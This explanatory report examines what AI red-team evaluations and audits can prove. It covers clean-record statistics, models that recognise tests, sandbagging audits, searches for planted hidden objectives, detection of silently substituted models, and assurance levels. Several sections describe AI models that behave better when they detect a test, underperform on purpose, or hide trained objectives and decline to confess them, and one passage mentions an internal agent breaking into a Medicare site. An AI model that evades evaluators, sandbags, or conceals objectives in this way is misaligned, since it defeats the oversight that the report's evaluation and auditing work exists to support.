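A clean test record, meaning one with no failures, is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that fails at some rate with one that fails half as often. If the models fail 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 200, the safer one is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean record on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If they fail 1 time in 1,000 and 1 time in 2,000, the safer one is only 1.3 times as likely to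 do so, which is hardly evidence that a model with a clean record is the safer one.

How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator initially thinks the two models are equally likely, and considers releasing the worse one 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's rule, she should ask for a clean record that favours the safer model by 100 to 1. That takes 915 prompts if the worse model fails 1 time in 100, and about 92,000 if it fails 1 time in 10,000. A small institute could easily manage 915, but it could manage 92,000 only if a program graded the answers, and then it would have to worry about the program's mistakes.

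### The prompts behind the bound

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the prompts are a fair sample of the uses the claim covers. Test sets often meet neither assumption.

Test writers commonly produce many prompts from one template. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 1,000 prompts then count as about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3 to about 1 percent. Kaur calls this a first approximation, but the more exact method also makes the clean record weaker evidence.

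Sampling several answers to each prompt can also make results confusing. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a much older model, covered 328 prompts with five answers each. For 4 of the prompts, the model gave at least one answer judged more harmful than a plain refusal. As Kaur points out, this puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer because the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. A government would want the rate per answer, because answers are what users receive.

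Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with about 9,000 real questions to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions, so the sets don't resemble ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

An institute can avoid much of this trouble by making a narrower claim. If the tax office runs a chatbot, the institute could take last year's questions, remove personal details, draw 1,000 at random and send each one once. The bound would then apply to that collection of questions, but not to an attacker, who deliberately searches for failures.

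### Models that recognise a test

The bounds also assume that a model treats a test like real use, but there is growing evidence against this. By 2025, evaluators had found that leading models could often tell tests from real conversations, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by asking them to classify conversations of both kinds. Two of the researchers work at the British institute. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones. The developers have since released several more generations, which are probably better still.

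A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness the evaluator measured. How a model interprets the test's purpose may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of capabilities, and recommends that evaluators report these interpretations separately. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which the model's safety behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signs of awareness, so recognition seems to affect behaviour in at least some models.

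A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 800 of an institute's 1,000 prompts. Only the other 200 provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5 percent instead of 0.3, or 150,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises every prompt, the clean record gives no bound, however many prompts the institute adds. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may behave recklessly if it works out that its actions have no real consequences.

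An institute with only API access can measure how recognisable its tests are, using software released by Li and colleagues that works with any test written for Inspect. The result can warn the institute that a score may be unreliable, but it can't be used to correct the score, because a model that hides its abilities might also hide that it has noticed the test. To find out whether recognition changes a closed model's behaviour, the institute would need white-box access so that it could suppress the signs of test awareness in the model's activations and rerun the test.

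### Showing that a model cannot do something

A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because the evaluators used poor prompts or too little compute, or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which it trained to underperform in tests. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify the sandbaggers by prompting the models, reading transcripts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

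Fine-tuning was much more useful for bringing out hidden abilities. After training on a single correct example of the task, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an institute that wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to settle that question. It can fine-tune the model and record the higher score.

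For this reason, an institute that wants to claim that a model can't do something should have a helpful-only version and permission to fine-tune it. Even this may not be enough, because the sandbagging in the experiment was planted and may be easier to remove than a strategy that a model develops on its own. The correct examples also came from a stronger model, which may not exist for the newest frontier model. Human experts would then have to write the examples, and they can't do that for a task nobody has managed.

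The institute should also show that its methods work. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose the procedure detects the ability in 90 percent of models that have it and falsely reports it in 10 percent of models that don't. A negative result is then 9 times as likely from a model without the ability as from a model with it (0.9 divided by 0.1). If the false alarm rate were 85 percent, a negative result would be only 1.5 times as likely (0.15 divided by 0.1).

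In this calculation, each trial is a whole testing campaign. An expert who writes 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. To run a second, the institute needs another expert who starts from scratch.

None of the arrangements in Britain, Japan or Australia is publicly known to include everything needed to support a claim that a model cannot do something. The British institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra supported claims about what the model could do, but not about the limits of its abilities.

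### The argument for looking inside

A model could pass all of these tests and still pursue an objective that its developer didn't intend. The argument that evaluators need access to a model's internals to find such problems comes largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The paper mainly argues that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about untested inputs unless the auditor adds assumptions. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who can query only the whole product can't study its filters and model separately.

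An auditor with access to a model's internals can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, which is often more efficient than guessing. She can also look for evidence that a particular failure won't happen. The paper's example is a model that might pander to users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals. With access to activations, she can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If every classifier she tries fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might still succeed.

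The paper also called for outside-the-box access, its term for access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. METR later used this kind of evidence at Anthropic when it compared the public and private versions of a risk report.

A 2025 experiment seemed to support the case for more access. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

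The result is striking, but the experiment involved only one model and one team without internal access, and a different API-only team might have done better. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. If it was mainly the data, an institute could ask to search the data without needing access to the weights.

### The case against relying on internals

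*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but assesses it more favorably. Outputs show how a system behaves in practice, and the same test works on systems with completely different internals. Black-box access also avoids some of the security risks of deeper access.

A stronger objection is that the tools for reading internals are unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 used various tools to question each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

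With ordinary conversation alone, one of the agent's guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58 percent. It used a second model to write many different openings for a text, which the tested model then continued. The tools that read or changed activations all did worse than the three best black-box tools. One activation tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the models began to admit to faults they didn't have.

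White-box tools helped in some cases. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent was right in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with a tool that translates activations into readable concepts. But with each of two black-box tools, it was right in 15 of 16. Results from probes for lies are also mixed, since probes that work well on familiar lies often fail on new kinds.

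An institute with an ordinary account may not be able to use the three best black-box tools. They need control over the raw text that goes into the model, or over the first words of its reply, and a commercial chat interface may not allow either. An institute could reasonably ask for that control before it asks for activations, because granting it reveals nothing about the model's internals.

The experiment is limited because its main results come from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Narrow training of this kind may also leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find, and more capable agents might make better use of white-box tools.

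Neither kind of tool can yet support a claim that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose an institute thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has one, and uses a search that finds hidden objectives 58 percent of the time, with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 4.5 percent (0.1 × 0.42, divided by 0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9). On the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22 percent, so a clean search would still leave a chance of about 8 percent. Those success rates are for behaviours that researchers planted, and nobody knows the rate for objectives that develop by accident.

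### Whether customers get the tested model

A provider might quietly serve a different model to cut costs or relieve busy servers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect this and found that most text-only methods were weak.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it, because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give a different one. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, whose weights are stored less precisely. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

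*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a better test, which works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 prompts and keeps one reply to each.
2. She runs her own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it.
3. She adjusts for settings such as temperature, which make all the replies more or less surprising together.
4. She counts the replies that are still very surprising, and compares the count with what honest providers' settings would produce.

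The replies cost less than $0.16 to collect. When another model answered 10 percent of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 percent of the time. But it never detected the substitution in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model.

The second step requires the weights. An institute can therefore check whether a cloud company is really serving an open-weight model, but it can't use this test on Claude or GPT-6. If it had early access, it could save the model's replies and compare them with replies from the public API after launch. A difference wouldn't prove that the developer had switched models, because a new system prompt would also change the replies. Similar replies wouldn't rule out a switch either. When Cai and colleagues made this kind of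 comparison on smaller models, they detected a compressed copy less than 20 percent of the time.

Such checks are more reliable when developers provide log-probabilities. A signed hash from a secure chip would be stronger still, if it came from the servers that handle customers' requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute have tested secure enclaves, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

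A product can change even if the model's weights don't, because the developer can give the model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Any finding about a product therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a list of changes that would make it out of date.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Each AAL describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, and at higher levels that conclusion is increasingly about the whole company. Charnock and colleagues' similarly named AL1 to AL3 instead describe what access the evaluator received.

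| Level | Access and time | Estimated cost | What an audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | API access to several versions, with reasoning and logits; weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews; several months | $1 million or more | Careless safety practices; selective reporting of test results | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample; long-running concealment |
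| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access and authority to examine anything; several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

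They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. One AAL-2 audit would use about a fifth of the Australian institute's yearly budget, according to the very rough cost estimates.

The arrangements institutes and private evaluators have used don't fit neatly into one level. British testers read Astra's raw reasoning before its release, which is close to AAL-1, but they were short of time. In its study of Anthropic, METR had the documents, interviews and months of work that AAL-2 requires, but it never tried the unreleased models. The European Commission has the legal power to request white-box access, but it is not publicly known to have used that power. An institute that downloads GLM-5.2 has full access to the model but learns almost nothing about the company that made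 it.

That last gap matters because an audit of one product can miss a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare site was an internal system, so an AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT could have been completely accurate without giving Australia any warning.

### A statement an API-only institute could defend

Brundage and colleagues give this example of an AAL-1 conclusion: a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This wording makes the access and time clear, but a reader can't tell how hard the evaluators looked or whether they would have found the ability if it were there.

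Kaur's reporting template would fill most of that gap. It has fields for the number of trials, what counted as one trial, the number of failures, the upper bound and the result of a positive control. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials.

The institute should also list what it asked for and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A government institute may prefer to report the refusal and let readers judge.

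With invented figures, a statement from an institute that had only an ordinary API account might read:

> From 2 to 27 November 2026 we tested this product through a public API account, with its safeguards on. We could not see the model's full reasoning or its internals, and the developer declined our request for a version without safeguards. The model completed 3 of our 40 practice cyber attacks at least once in ten attempts, with up to $50 of computing per attempt. We read the transcripts and found no cheating. The model can do at least this much, and a more skilled user may get further. Of the 200 jailbreaks we tried, 11 produced harmful instructions, and we have sent them to the developer. We also drew 1,000 questions at random from those the public sent to the tax office's chatbot last year, and put each to the model once. Two people read every reply and found none harmful. If the model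 treats our tests like real use, it would give harmful replies to fewer than 0.3 percent of the questions in that collection (95 percent confidence). When we asked, the model identified 310 of the 1,000 conversations as tests. If we count only the other 690, the bound is 0.43 percent. We did not establish what the model cannot do, whether it has hidden objectives, or whether every customer receives the model we tested. These findings no longer apply if the developer changes the model, its system prompt, its tools or its filters.
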